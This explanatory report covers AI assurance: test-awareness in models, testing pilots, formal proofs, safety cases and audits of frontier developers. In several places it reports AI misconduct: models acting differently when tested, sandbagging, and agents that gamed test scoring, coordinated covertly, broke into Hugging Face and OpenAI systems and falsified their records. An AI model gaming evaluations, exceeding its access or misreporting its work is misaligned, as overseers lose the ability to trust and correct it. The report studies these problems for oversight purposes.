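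A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise the conditions of an official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test was running. A language model can develop similar behaviour without anyone programming it. Test prompts often have recognisable features, such as suspiciously neat details or a dilemma with an obvious right answer, and current models can often distinguish them from real requests. If training rewarded careful behaviour on prompts like these, the model may handle them more carefully than a real employer's messy files. Thirty thousand trials without a failure would then put an upper limit on the failure rate in tests but leave the rate in actual use unknown. Assessors can reduce the problem by building tests from real logs and comparing the results with a sample of actual use, though they can't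 be sure they have removed every clue.

### A developer's assessment of its own system

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, tried testing as a form of assurance on a system they had rebuilt. The system runs an interactive film whose story changes with the viewer's apparent emotion, which a model classifies from webcam photographs as anger, fear, calm or surprise. The researchers used an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, which works like a long questionnaire about six aspects of trustworthiness. They covered two, reliability and fairness, and left out others for lack of time.

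The first version of the model classified 54% of images correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing. Its documentation included that figure but not the model's confidence in its answers. Further testing showed that this confidence was about 27%, barely above the 25% expected if the model had rated all four emotions equally likely. The original data also had no labels for race, age or gender, so nobody could have compared results across groups. The researchers built a larger model, added photographs and used software to estimate each person's race, age and gender, so any errors in those estimates carry over into the fairness results.

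The new model was correct on 79% of its training images but 68% of its test images, which shows why held-out data matters. It did slightly better on women's faces than on men's (70% against 66%), and better on white people's faces than on African Americans' (nearly 70% against 62%). Blurring the images cut accuracy to 55%, but accuracy stayed above 66% with simulated head coverings, dark lighting and light noise.

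The researchers concluded that the system met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness. Its accuracy exceeded the 60% minimum, and they considered the gaps between groups acceptable. However, the model was right about only 46% of people aged 70 or over. The researchers accepted this because they couldn't find more photographs of older people, who weren't the film's main audience. That may be reasonable for an art installation, and they say the problem would need to be fixed before the system was used for anything else. But a buyer with older customers wouldn't learn about the problem from a certificate that said only "fairness: passed".

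Autischer and colleagues also count the rise in the model's confidence, from 27% to 79%, as an improvement in reliability. A calibration test might not show an improvement. The first model's confidence was far below its accuracy, while the second model's appears to be about ten points above its accuracy, and in many uses an overconfident model is more dangerous than an underconfident one. The exercise was still useful because it led the researchers to collect data and run tests that they had not collected or run before, although no outsider checked the pass marks they set.

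### Singapore's trial with outside testers

Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that the pilot matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 independent specialist firms, which tested their applications. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places, and from ten industries, including banking and healthcare. Uses of the applications included summarising documents, answering questions, translating text and writing code. Twelve applications were for internal users, and in most cases a person remained involved in the work.

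The organisers accepted only applications that were live or about to go live. Firms had to run technical tests rather than review procedures, and they had to test the whole application as well as any model inside it. AI Verify Foundation gives two reasons for testing the whole application. First, a hospital can tolerate fewer invented facts than an internal helpdesk, even if both use the same model. Second, applications connect the model to other data and software, any of which can fail. For example, a CV tool might rank an applicant last because the program that extracts text from PDFs dropped half the page, and testing the language model alone would not reveal the fault.

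Deciding what to test was harder than it sounds. Most organisations cared about accuracy and robustness, compliance with the rules for their use, and harmful content. They rarely used standard benchmarks, except to check for harmful content in applications open to the public. Most used test data made for their own application, and many added red teaming or simulations of unusual cases. No participant had the right data ready. The foundation advises testers to check intermediate steps as well as final outputs, and considers this necessary for AI agents, which take a series of actions on their own.

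Testers judged the results mainly through human review or by having another language model grade them. The foundation thinks human review alone will be too slow at scale, but recommends designing AI judges carefully and calibrating them against people. Kelly and colleagues' exam shows how hard it is to check such a judge fully. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro grade all the answers and Claude Fable 5.2 review the ones Gemini marked wrong. Claude considered only 3% of those possibly right. This suggests that Gemini failed few answers unfairly, but the review couldn't find wrong answers that Gemini had passed, which matter more in a safety test.

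According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*, the organisers published their findings on 29 May 2025, less than four months after the pilot's launch. Participants asked for industry standards on what to test and how, and for an accreditation scheme for testers. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes a continuing programme that opened in July 2025. The pilot was mainly meant to collect working practices. Finding out whether the tests predict failures in use would require following the same applications for longer.

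### Machine-checked proofs

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input within stated limits, while even 30,000 tests cover only 30,000 inputs. In formal verification, someone writes a property that a program should have, in a language precise enough for a computer, then constructs a proof that the program has it. A small, well-studied program called a proof checker confirms each step.

Proofs like these used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The team started from fuzz tests, in which a computer runs a program on random or distorted inputs to see if it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude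 proved for 239 such tests that the program would finish without crashing or misusing memory on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, which is far more inputs than a fuzzer could ever try. The work took a few weeks, and Claude fixed some bugs along the way.

Readers don't have to trust Claude to accept these proofs, since a separate checker verified them. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of AI agents, likewise allows AI to help produce formal evidence but requires that others be able to inspect it independently. Readers still have to accept the proofs' assumptions. Anthropic's proofs describe programs that do one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V chip. Most laptops and servers use other chips. About a week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026)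 presented a comparable proof for a program on the far more common x86 design. Both projects examined the compiled program that the chip runs, so a faulty compiler can't invalidate the result.

A verified program can still fail because of a fault in code the proof doesn't cover. A programmer who ran fuzz tests on a verified version of the compression library zlib found a memory error in the software underneath it. A proof also leaves out any property that nobody wrote down, so a compression library proved never to crash could still return the wrong file.

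The hardest part of formal verification is now writing down the right property, because a proof checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that AI has made proofs easier to produce and that the bottleneck is now specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but independent evidence supports them. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark for verified code, and found that 80 of its 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong, although its creators had accepted every one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that when AI translates plain-language requirements into formal ones, the result usually has valid syntax but often has the wrong meaning.

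For the CV tool, an engineer could probably prove that the software deletes every applicant's name before the CV reaches the model, because ordinary code does the deleting and "the name field is empty" is an exact property. The proof wouldn't show that the ranking ignores ethnicity, which the model might infer from a postcode or school. To prove that the ranking is fair, the engineer would need exact definitions of fairness and of a qualified applicant, and a mathematical description of the people who apply.

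Proving that a model is safe would require a much fuller specification, one that defines every relevant harm and describes how people will use the model and what will happen afterwards. A paragraph about bank procedures, for example, might help one reader avoid fraud and another commit it, so the text alone isn't enough to judge whether producing it was safe. No one has written such a specification for a general-purpose model, so a proof checker can't verify that one is safe.

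Supporters of formal methods are more optimistic. *Position: Formal Methods are the Principled Foundation of Safe AI* (2025) argues that these methods can prove that a trained model has desired safety properties, and so justify more trust than benchmarks or bug-hunting. This is plausible where the property can be stated exactly, for example that tiny changes to an image never change a small classifier's answer. The disagreement is about how many of the properties people care about can be stated that exactly. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends proofs for the software and infrastructure around AI systems, where they can eliminate whole classes of vulnerability, but accepts that they can't remove every risk.

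Many small guarantees don't necessarily add up to a large one either. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* highlights a study of AI agents that carry out transactions for customers. In that study, software that blocked most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead the agents to complete their tasks safely.

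## Putting evidence into an argument: assurance cases

Suppose the CV vendor gives an employer its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a spreadsheet of test results and a machine-checked proof that the software deletes names before ranking anyone. The employer wants to know whether qualified women will get a fair chance of an interview. All three documents may be accurate, but someone still has to explain how they bear on that question and what else would have to be true. For example, the test results matter only if the test CVs resemble the ones the employer will receive, and neither the certificate nor the proof shows whether they do.

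An assurance case is a written argument that starts with a top claim about the system and the context in which the claim should hold. The writer breaks the top claim into sub-claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence, gives a reason for each step (the inference), and lists the assumptions. If the top claim is about safety, engineers call the assurance case a safety case. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people who had worked on real cases. One interviewee had safety documents running to hundreds of pages and used a case to show what each piece of evidence was for.

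### Origins and notation

Britain formally introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Under this approach, a regulator sets a goal and the operator argues that its plant meets it, which leaves more room for unusual designs than a fixed list of technical rules does.

Engineers usually draw the argument as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, "goals" are claims, "strategies" explain how the writer divided a goal into smaller ones, and "solutions" point to evidence. The main alternative is claims-arguments-evidence. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes a recent version, in which arguments are rules that connect evidence and sub-claims to the claim above, and "side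 claims" give extra justification for a step. A reviewer can then accept all the evidence and still object to a step in the argument. Both notations are optional. Of the 19 people Diemert and colleagues interviewed, 17 had used a structured notation and 13 had written cases in ordinary prose.

### A small case for the CV tool

The vendor's top claim might be that employers who use version 4 to fill sales jobs in Britain during 2027 will shortlist qualified women at no less than 90% of the rate for qualified men. The version, type of job, country and year are the claim's context. Four sub-claims could support the top claim.

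| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Version 4 meets the nine-tenths ratio on the test CVs | Results on 5,000 past applications | The recruiters who marked applicants as qualified judged women and men alike |
| 2. The test CVs resemble those employers will receive | A comparison with recent applications | Next year's applicants will be like this year's |
| 3. Employers will use the version and settings that the vendor tested | Release logs and approval records | No supplier will change the underlying model unannounced |
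| 4. Recruiters will shortlist from the top of the ranking | Usage logs from ten employers | Other employers behave like these ten |

If the tool met the ratio on realistic CVs, and employers use the same tool and follow its rankings, their shortlists should meet the ratio too. This inference depends on all four sub-claims. If recruiters ignore the ranking, for instance, the tool's test results are weak evidence of who gets an interview.

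The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives some support to the third sub-claim, because an auditor has sampled the vendor's approval records. The proof about names does not belong in the table, because a tool can fall short of the ratio even if its inputs contain no names.

### Confidence in the whole argument

If an assessor is 95% confident in each of the four sub-claims, and the doubts about them are independent, the assessor's confidence that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. The 95% here is a degree of belief, unlike the 95% bounds that statisticians calculate from test failures.

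If the doubts aren't independent, joint confidence depends on how they overlap. Each of the four sub-claims has a 5% chance of being false. If no two can be false together, those chances add up to 20%, and joint confidence is 80%, the lowest possible. If all four would fail together, perhaps because they rely on the same faulty logs, joint confidence stays at 95%. These figures are correct only if the inference from the sub-claims to the main claim is certain. If the assessor is only 95% sure of that inference, the figure for independent doubts falls from 81% to 77%.

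In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied both calculations to a fragment of a case about whether an AI model could help cyberattackers. They say that independent doubts add up exactly, but this is true only of doubts that never overlap. Independent doubts sometimes overlap, which is why the CV tool gets 81% rather than 80%. The fragment had seven components, counting the justifications for each step, and to be 95% confident in the fragment they would have needed about 99.3% confidence in each component. They thought this would be extremely difficult, and the fragment was only a small part of the full case.

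The arithmetic also gives more thorough arguments lower scores. A vendor that forgot about recruiters and left out the fourth sub-claim would calculate 86% instead of 81%, even though its argument would be worse. A second, independent line of evidence for the same sub-claim can raise confidence, but the simple formulas don't account for it. Barrett and colleagues note that the method's inventors allow manual adjustments, which bring back the subjectivity that the numbers were supposed to reduce.

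### Attacking a sub-claim

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, proposes recording defeaters in the assurance case, along with how its writers dealt with them, and using that record to judge how much confidence the case deserves.

Suppose a reviewer challenges the second sub-claim because the vendor took its test CVs from a graduate recruitment scheme, where few applicants have had a career break. The vendor checks recent applications for sales jobs and finds that a fifth of qualified women have had a break of over a year, compared with 4% of qualified men. The tool gives people with breaks a low rank, whatever their sex. When the vendor rebuilds the test set to match real applicants, the ratio falls from 0.93 to 0.85.

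The second sub-claim is false, and the first is still true but no longer helps support the top claim. The vendor could exclude applicants with career breaks from that claim, which would be honest but not much use to an employer who receives their CVs. Instead it retrains the model so that breaks don't count against applicants and tests it on fresh CVs with a realistic share of breaks. The ratio is now 0.94. The retrained tool is version 5, so the vendor must rewrite the top claim for it and collect new release records. It should also check regularly whether the mix of applicants has changed, because the second sub-claim could become false again.

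Specialists disagree about whether an assurance case deserves more confidence after a doubt has been raised and answered than it did before. According to Diemert and colleagues, some think that answering the doubt only restores the original confidence, while others give credit for the work of finding and answering it. One method reports how many doubts, or "defeaters", have been resolved out of the total, such as 24 out of 25. A vendor could improve that score by inventing trivial doubts and answering them.

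In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form for recording defeaters. They reviewed 46 papers, drew up 16 criteria for good records, and organised the form around what, why, who, when, where and how. A card for the career breaks would identify the sub-claim being challenged, the reviewer's expertise, the assumption that had failed, the fix and any remaining risk. It would also record what should reopen the question, such as a new customer in an industry where breaks are more common. An engineer who joined the vendor two years later could then see why the test set includes so many career breaks.

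Their worked example concerns a drone whose sensors sometimes disagree about nearby aircraft. According to the card, this happened on 15 of 100 test missions, and the fix isn't available on every model. The card also lists delays of over 1.5 seconds as breaches of a two-second limit without explaining how, so a completed card can still contain a doubtful statement. Gohar and colleagues filled in the cards themselves and left user studies for later. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a company records minor doubts and omits serious ones.

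### What AI safety cases have left out

Supporters of safety cases for AI often point to their long use in nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering and law at the University of York, argue that this history justifies using safety cases for AI only if AI developers also adopt the accompanying methods. They think AI researchers have mostly used just the name and the diagrams.

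Safety engineers begin by listing hazards. They try to remove each one or make it less likely or less severe, decide who accepts the remaining risk, and keep the case up to date until the system is retired. Much of the AI work that Feakins and colleagues examined focuses on the decision to release a finished model and argues that tests found nothing unacceptable. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, not just because test planes didn't crash. They also criticise a published template that goes directly from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without arguing why the evidence is enough.

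The small case for the CV tool has the first of these faults. It was built by starting from a test result and working out what would make that result hold in real use, so career breaks came up only when a reviewer challenged it. A safety engineer would have started with the reasons a qualified woman could miss out on an interview, such as a career break or a PDF reader that drops half her CV. The vendor could then have designed against each one before running any tests.

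Their criticism is convincing for companies that train their own models. It's harder to apply to a CV vendor that rents one, because the vendor may be unable to find out what its supplier did during training. Feakins and colleagues also illustrate their alternative only with a GSN diagram covering two hazards of advanced AI. The evidence in the diagram comes from published research, not from the records of a particular model, so it doesn't show that a developer could complete such a case.

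### Confirmation bias and false precision

In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the aircraft's safety case to the original manufacturers. The judge who led the inquiry said in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), that 40% of the risks had not been properly dealt with, including the fatal one, and that very few people at the aircraft's base knew the case existed. He complained that people wrote military safety cases to argue that equipment was safe, when they should have looked for what might make it unsafe. He also warned of "false comfort in complexity", having seen GSN diagrams that were yards long.

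Ryan Greenblatt expects similar problems at AI companies. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he argues that writing a safety case makes researchers look for reasons a model is safe, and that a company probably wouldn't stop if they found none. He prefers a risk report, which collects the strongest evidence on both sides. The main counterargument he gives is that a developer should have to show its model is safe, and that a risk report could let it proceed because nobody has compelling evidence of danger. Greenblatt agrees about the burden of proof but thinks that in practice companies would just write bad safety cases.

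Barrett and colleagues accept that writers will be biased and suggest appointing opponents, first inside the company and then outside it, to look for defeaters. They compare this to a trial, where nobody expects the defence lawyer to be neutral. There is some evidence that it helps. One person told Diemert and colleagues that their team had written a safety case for every release of a product, then looked for defeaters for the first time and found about 25 problems it had never noticed, about a dozen of them hard to fix. This is one person's recollection, and the researchers recruited their sample through their own contacts. The account also suggests that looking for defeaters helped more than the safety case format did, because the earlier safety cases had missed all 25 problems.

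An assurance case does give critics specific claims to challenge. A vendor can tick "bias testing completed" on a checklist whether or not its test CVs include career breaks. In an assurance case, it has to claim that the test CVs are realistic, and a reviewer can ask how it knows. Neither a checklist nor an assurance case helps with an assumption that nobody has thought of.

The objection about false precision is harder to answer. Thirteen of the 19 people in Diemert and colleagues' study disliked putting numbers on confidence, although only two had definitely used such methods on a real system. One worry was that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because engineers are used to trusting numbers. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce published examples of these methods, but mostly failed or got implausible results.

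*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which an organisation considers an AI system acceptable because its estimated risk score of 0.18 is below the organisation's threshold of 0.25. The example includes no margin of error and doesn't explain why 0.25 is the right threshold. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues noticed a similar gap in a trial case they had written for a fictional company. Its top claim was that the chance of unacceptable harm was below 1 in 10,000, but they recorded that they hadn't derived this target and left the point open.

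More testing wouldn't close that gap. The CV case has the same weakness, because none of its evidence shows why nine-tenths is fair. Numbers are still useful for comparing doubts. An assessor who was 99% sure of three sub-claims and 70% sure that the test CVs were realistic would know to examine the CVs next, even if both figures were rough.

### Sectors and AI developers that use them

Diemert and colleagues report that standards or regulations require assurance cases in parts of the car, rail, nuclear, defence, and oil and gas industries. Compliance was one of the two most common reasons their 19 interviewees gave for writing an assurance case. Only six had used an assessment of confidence to help decide whether to deploy a system. Safety cases have also spread to healthcare and high-rise buildings. GSN is well established in defence. By 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft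 had a safety case that used it.

The British nuclear industry is now trying to make its safety cases more useful. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* recommended returning them to their original purpose, as documents for operators' own use and "not a paper exercise for regulatory approval". The prime minister accepted all 47 recommendations, according to the British Safety Council's *A new path for nuclear*.

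The use of safety cases in AI is more tentative. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged developers to start writing and sharing safety cases and to commit to using them in future deployment decisions. The UK's AI Security Institute made them a research topic the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in the safety frameworks they published in 2024 and 2025. But of the 13 documents on AI safety cases that Feakins and colleagues list, 11 are research papers, templates or sketches, and the other two are those companies' frameworks.

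Anthropic has since published a 104-page risk report under version 3 of its policy. The report, organised by type of catastrophic risk, is closer to the format Greenblatt prefers. But *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the report, says that some risks are conspicuously missing and suggests that future editions include a section called "Risks Not Considered", with a reason for each omission.

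## Audits of frontier AI developers: access, independence and levels of assurance

Readers of an AI company's risk report can sometimes notice that a risk is missing, but they can't check whether the company ran its tests as described or published only the flattering results. The CV vendor has the same problem if it rents its model from a frontier AI developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models.

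Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to examine frontier AI developers using information the public doesn't have. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

### The limits of an ordinary account

Suppose a tester with a normal subscription asks a model to help with a cyberattack, and the model refuses. The tester can't tell whether the model lacks the ability, was trained to refuse, or would have helped if a separate filter hadn't blocked the request. If only the filter prevented it, an attacker who bypasses the filter may get very capable help.

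The tester can also test only what the developer sells. Developers keep research models, older versions, variants for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI said it had not intended for release. A tester with only a customer's access could not have tested that model before the break-in.

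The public product can also change after the test. Even if it doesn't, its good behaviour doesn't show whether thieves could copy the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and run the model without filters. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a conclusion that is right about the part an auditor examined but wrong about the company as a whole.

An ordinary account is still the best tool for some tests. For example, a tester checking whether the developer notices someone splitting a harmful project across several accounts has to look like any other customer, because the developer might treat an auditor's accounts differently.

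### What deeper access adds

An auditor can investigate the refusal with a version of the model whose safeguards the developer has removed. Running the same requests on both versions separates what the model can do from what the safeguards stop. The unprotected version's score also estimates the worst case, in which an attacker defeats every safeguard. That estimate may be too low, since a skilled attacker might get more out of the model than the auditor did. If the developer allows it, the auditor can train the model further on dangerous tasks and measure how much it improves.

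Sandbagging is when a model deliberately does badly on a test. Access to the model's internals (the numerical activity inside the network as it produces an answer) can help an auditor look for it. The auditor may also get to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, which developers often hide from customers. If that reasoning shows the model working out how to fail a test convincingly, it is much better evidence of sandbagging than the low score.

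Training records show what data the developer used and how the model changed between versions. An auditor can search the data for leaked test questions, and can add up the computing power used and compare the total with the training runs the developer has declared. A large gap could mean an undisclosed model or poor bookkeeping. Brundage and colleagues say this accounting is technically difficult, so auditors with less access will probably have to accept the developer's figures without checking them.

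Decision logs and interviews show how the developer acts on its test results. Suppose its policy forbids releasing a model until the safety team has approved it. The log might show that approval came two hours after a 200-page test report arrived. The auditor could ask the people involved whether anyone had read the report and whether they had felt free to say no. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might ask the same questions, but an auditor who has also rerun the tests can judge whether approval was reasonable.

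### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how far to trust an audit's conclusion. At level 1, the auditor takes most of the developer's statements at face value. At level 4, the auditor assumes the developer may be trying to cheat. At each level, the auditor also has all the access granted at the levels below.

| Level and duration | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Sample conclusion | Estimated cost |
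|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: a few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safeguards on or off; chain of thought; some internal documents and key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | "In three weeks we found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack" | $300,000 to $600,000 |
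| AAL-2, moderate: several months | Some model internals; samples of training logs; computing records; safety cases; decision records; staff from several teams | Negligence; policies that staff ignore; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | "We reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure" | $1 million or more |
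| AAL-3, high: several years | All models, training data and relevant staff; continuous monitoring; internal messages about safety | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties; compromised hardware | "We can see every major training run, and computing records show no hidden ones above the agreed size" | Several million dollars a year |
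| AAL-4, very high: continuous | Several independent teams; tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | "The company kept to the agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade our checks" | Several million dollars a year |

The assurance level describes how thoroughly the auditor looked, so an auditor could conclude at level 3 that a company's safeguards are terrible. Brundage and colleagues give their cost estimates "with very high uncertainty" and acknowledge that level 1 wouldn't count as an audit under some other industries' standards.

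They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They judge levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, though investment might make level 3 possible in early 2027 and level 4 later that year. The main obstacle is that an auditor at these levels has to be confident that nothing important is missing. That is hard because an employee could carry a model out of the building on a USB stick, and a company can switch off a safety feature in moments.

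Nobody has yet validated the scale. Brundage and colleagues call their descriptions "preliminary sketches" and report no trial in which auditors at level 2 caught faults that auditors at level 1 had missed. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI, including METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, so they have experience of doing audits but also an interest in demand for them.

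Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits, although METR did the review before they published the scale. No developer appears to have published an audit labelled with one of the levels since then. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says that AVERI, the institute behind the paper, doesn't aim to be an auditor itself but plans some pilot audits.

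### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident

At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessors had only the same access as ordinary users. A few got early or deeper access under confidential contracts. Most assessments were one-off tests of what a model could do, and few covered how the company made decisions.

The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in went deeper but covered only one incident. METR had called for independent researchers to investigate serious cases of AI misbehaviour, or at least to review the company's own investigation, as The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse the break-in, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and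 Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who has criticised safety cases.

On 29 July they agreed seven questions with OpenAI, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI asked for the seventh question, on whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The agreed period ended on 13 July, although the agents later compromised OpenAI's own systems.

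The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their chains of thought. They also received about 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. They couldn't run the main model themselves or search OpenAI's systems directly, but they could ask for more data, which OpenAI supplied several times.

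Those extra requests made the report noticeably better. OpenAI had originally planned a single two-day visit, and Wijk and colleagues say they substantially revised and expanded it after each return visit. For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third, OpenAI added a set of 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board during the main week.

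They concluded that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated on the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how to cheat the automated scoring of their test, in which many tasks were impossible.

The investigation did not cover several questions that might matter more to an outsider: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. The investigators had no criteria to judge OpenAI against, so their work was an incident investigation rather than an audit in the usual sense. It also doesn't fit neatly into the assurance levels, because they had access to more raw evidence about one week than a level 1 auditor would normally get, but very little evidence about the company.

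The transcripts were often millions of words long, and nobody could have read them all in six days. The investigators therefore used AI agents to do most of the reading, and OpenAI provided about $400,000 in free computing credits to run them. That amount is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire level 1 audit. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) discusses the credits as part of the wider question of who should be allowed to check AI companies. The investigators took no fee, but their agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident.

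Wijk and colleagues report that the model made errors they didn't notice for some time, and that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. Agents had also falsified small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators spot-checked what they could, but they are less confident in these findings than they would be for an incident small enough to analyse by hand.

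OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. One visible redaction covers how OpenAI trained and used the main model. The investigators state at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also changed some of the emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on a draft. Auditors commonly let a company correct factual errors, but readers cannot compare the drafts.

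### Who pays and who chooses the auditor

A commercial auditor would depend on OpenAI for its fee as well as its access. Paying the same fee whatever the auditor finds helps only a little, because the auditor may still worry about losing next year's contract. Refusing fees doesn't fully solve the problem either, because METR needs developers' goodwill to see their next models and could lose that access by publishing harsh findings. There's no evidence that this risk softened the Hugging Face report, which is embarrassing to OpenAI in places.

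Brundage and colleagues wanted the field to make progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, before the present arrangement became entrenched. Instead, the largest companies have promised to hire their own auditors. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk signed a voluntary accord with President Trump (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Each company is to set up internal controls, have an "independent external auditor" assess whether they work, and form a board committee to review the auditor's reports. The six companies have since agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). Control standards and board reviews are due in January, so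 companies may choose their auditors before they settle what the auditors will check.

Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An auditor might agree to leave out a major risk, or might have helped design the controls it was assessing. Desai runs Schellman, the accredited certifier, which would benefit from rules that favour firms like itself. But the accord does leave these points undefined, so readers of the first reports will need to check what each auditor agreed to examine.

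One set of remedies lets developers keep choosing their auditors but restricts the auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, that firms should keep consulting separate from auditing, and that people should wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. Financial auditors often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees as a threat to their independence. That limit may be impractical for frontier AI audits, because a specialist firm has so few developers to work for.

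Brundage and colleagues would add a body to oversee auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal to supervise the auditors of listed companies. An equivalent for AI would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. An auditor tempted to please a client would then risk losing its accreditation, although the client would still choose the auditor.

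Pooled funding weakens the link between one company's money and one auditor's income. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that an independent non-profit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The non-profit would set minimum requirements for assessors, such as red-teaming experience and good security, and keep a list of approved methods. Having a non-profit in charge could also ease antitrust concerns about rival companies pooling their money.

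The most thorough proposal is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026). A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies and assign an auditor to each audit, so developers could not shop for a lenient auditor or threaten to replace a strict one. But paying the fees would be voluntary, and companies with the most to hide have the least reason to join. The proposal also warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more open to partisan influence, which could extend to a clearinghouse under direct government oversight.

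Insurers could also pay for audits, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues think this option deserves particular attention, but they don't recommend any one way of paying for audits because there is little evidence about which works. An experiment on auditors' pay in Gujarat, India, is one of the few direct tests.

Any scheme that changes who pays the auditor also needs a law or contract that gives the auditor a right of access. An auditor assigned by a clearinghouse would learn little if the developer offered only an ordinary user account. Brundage and colleagues suggest that when a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

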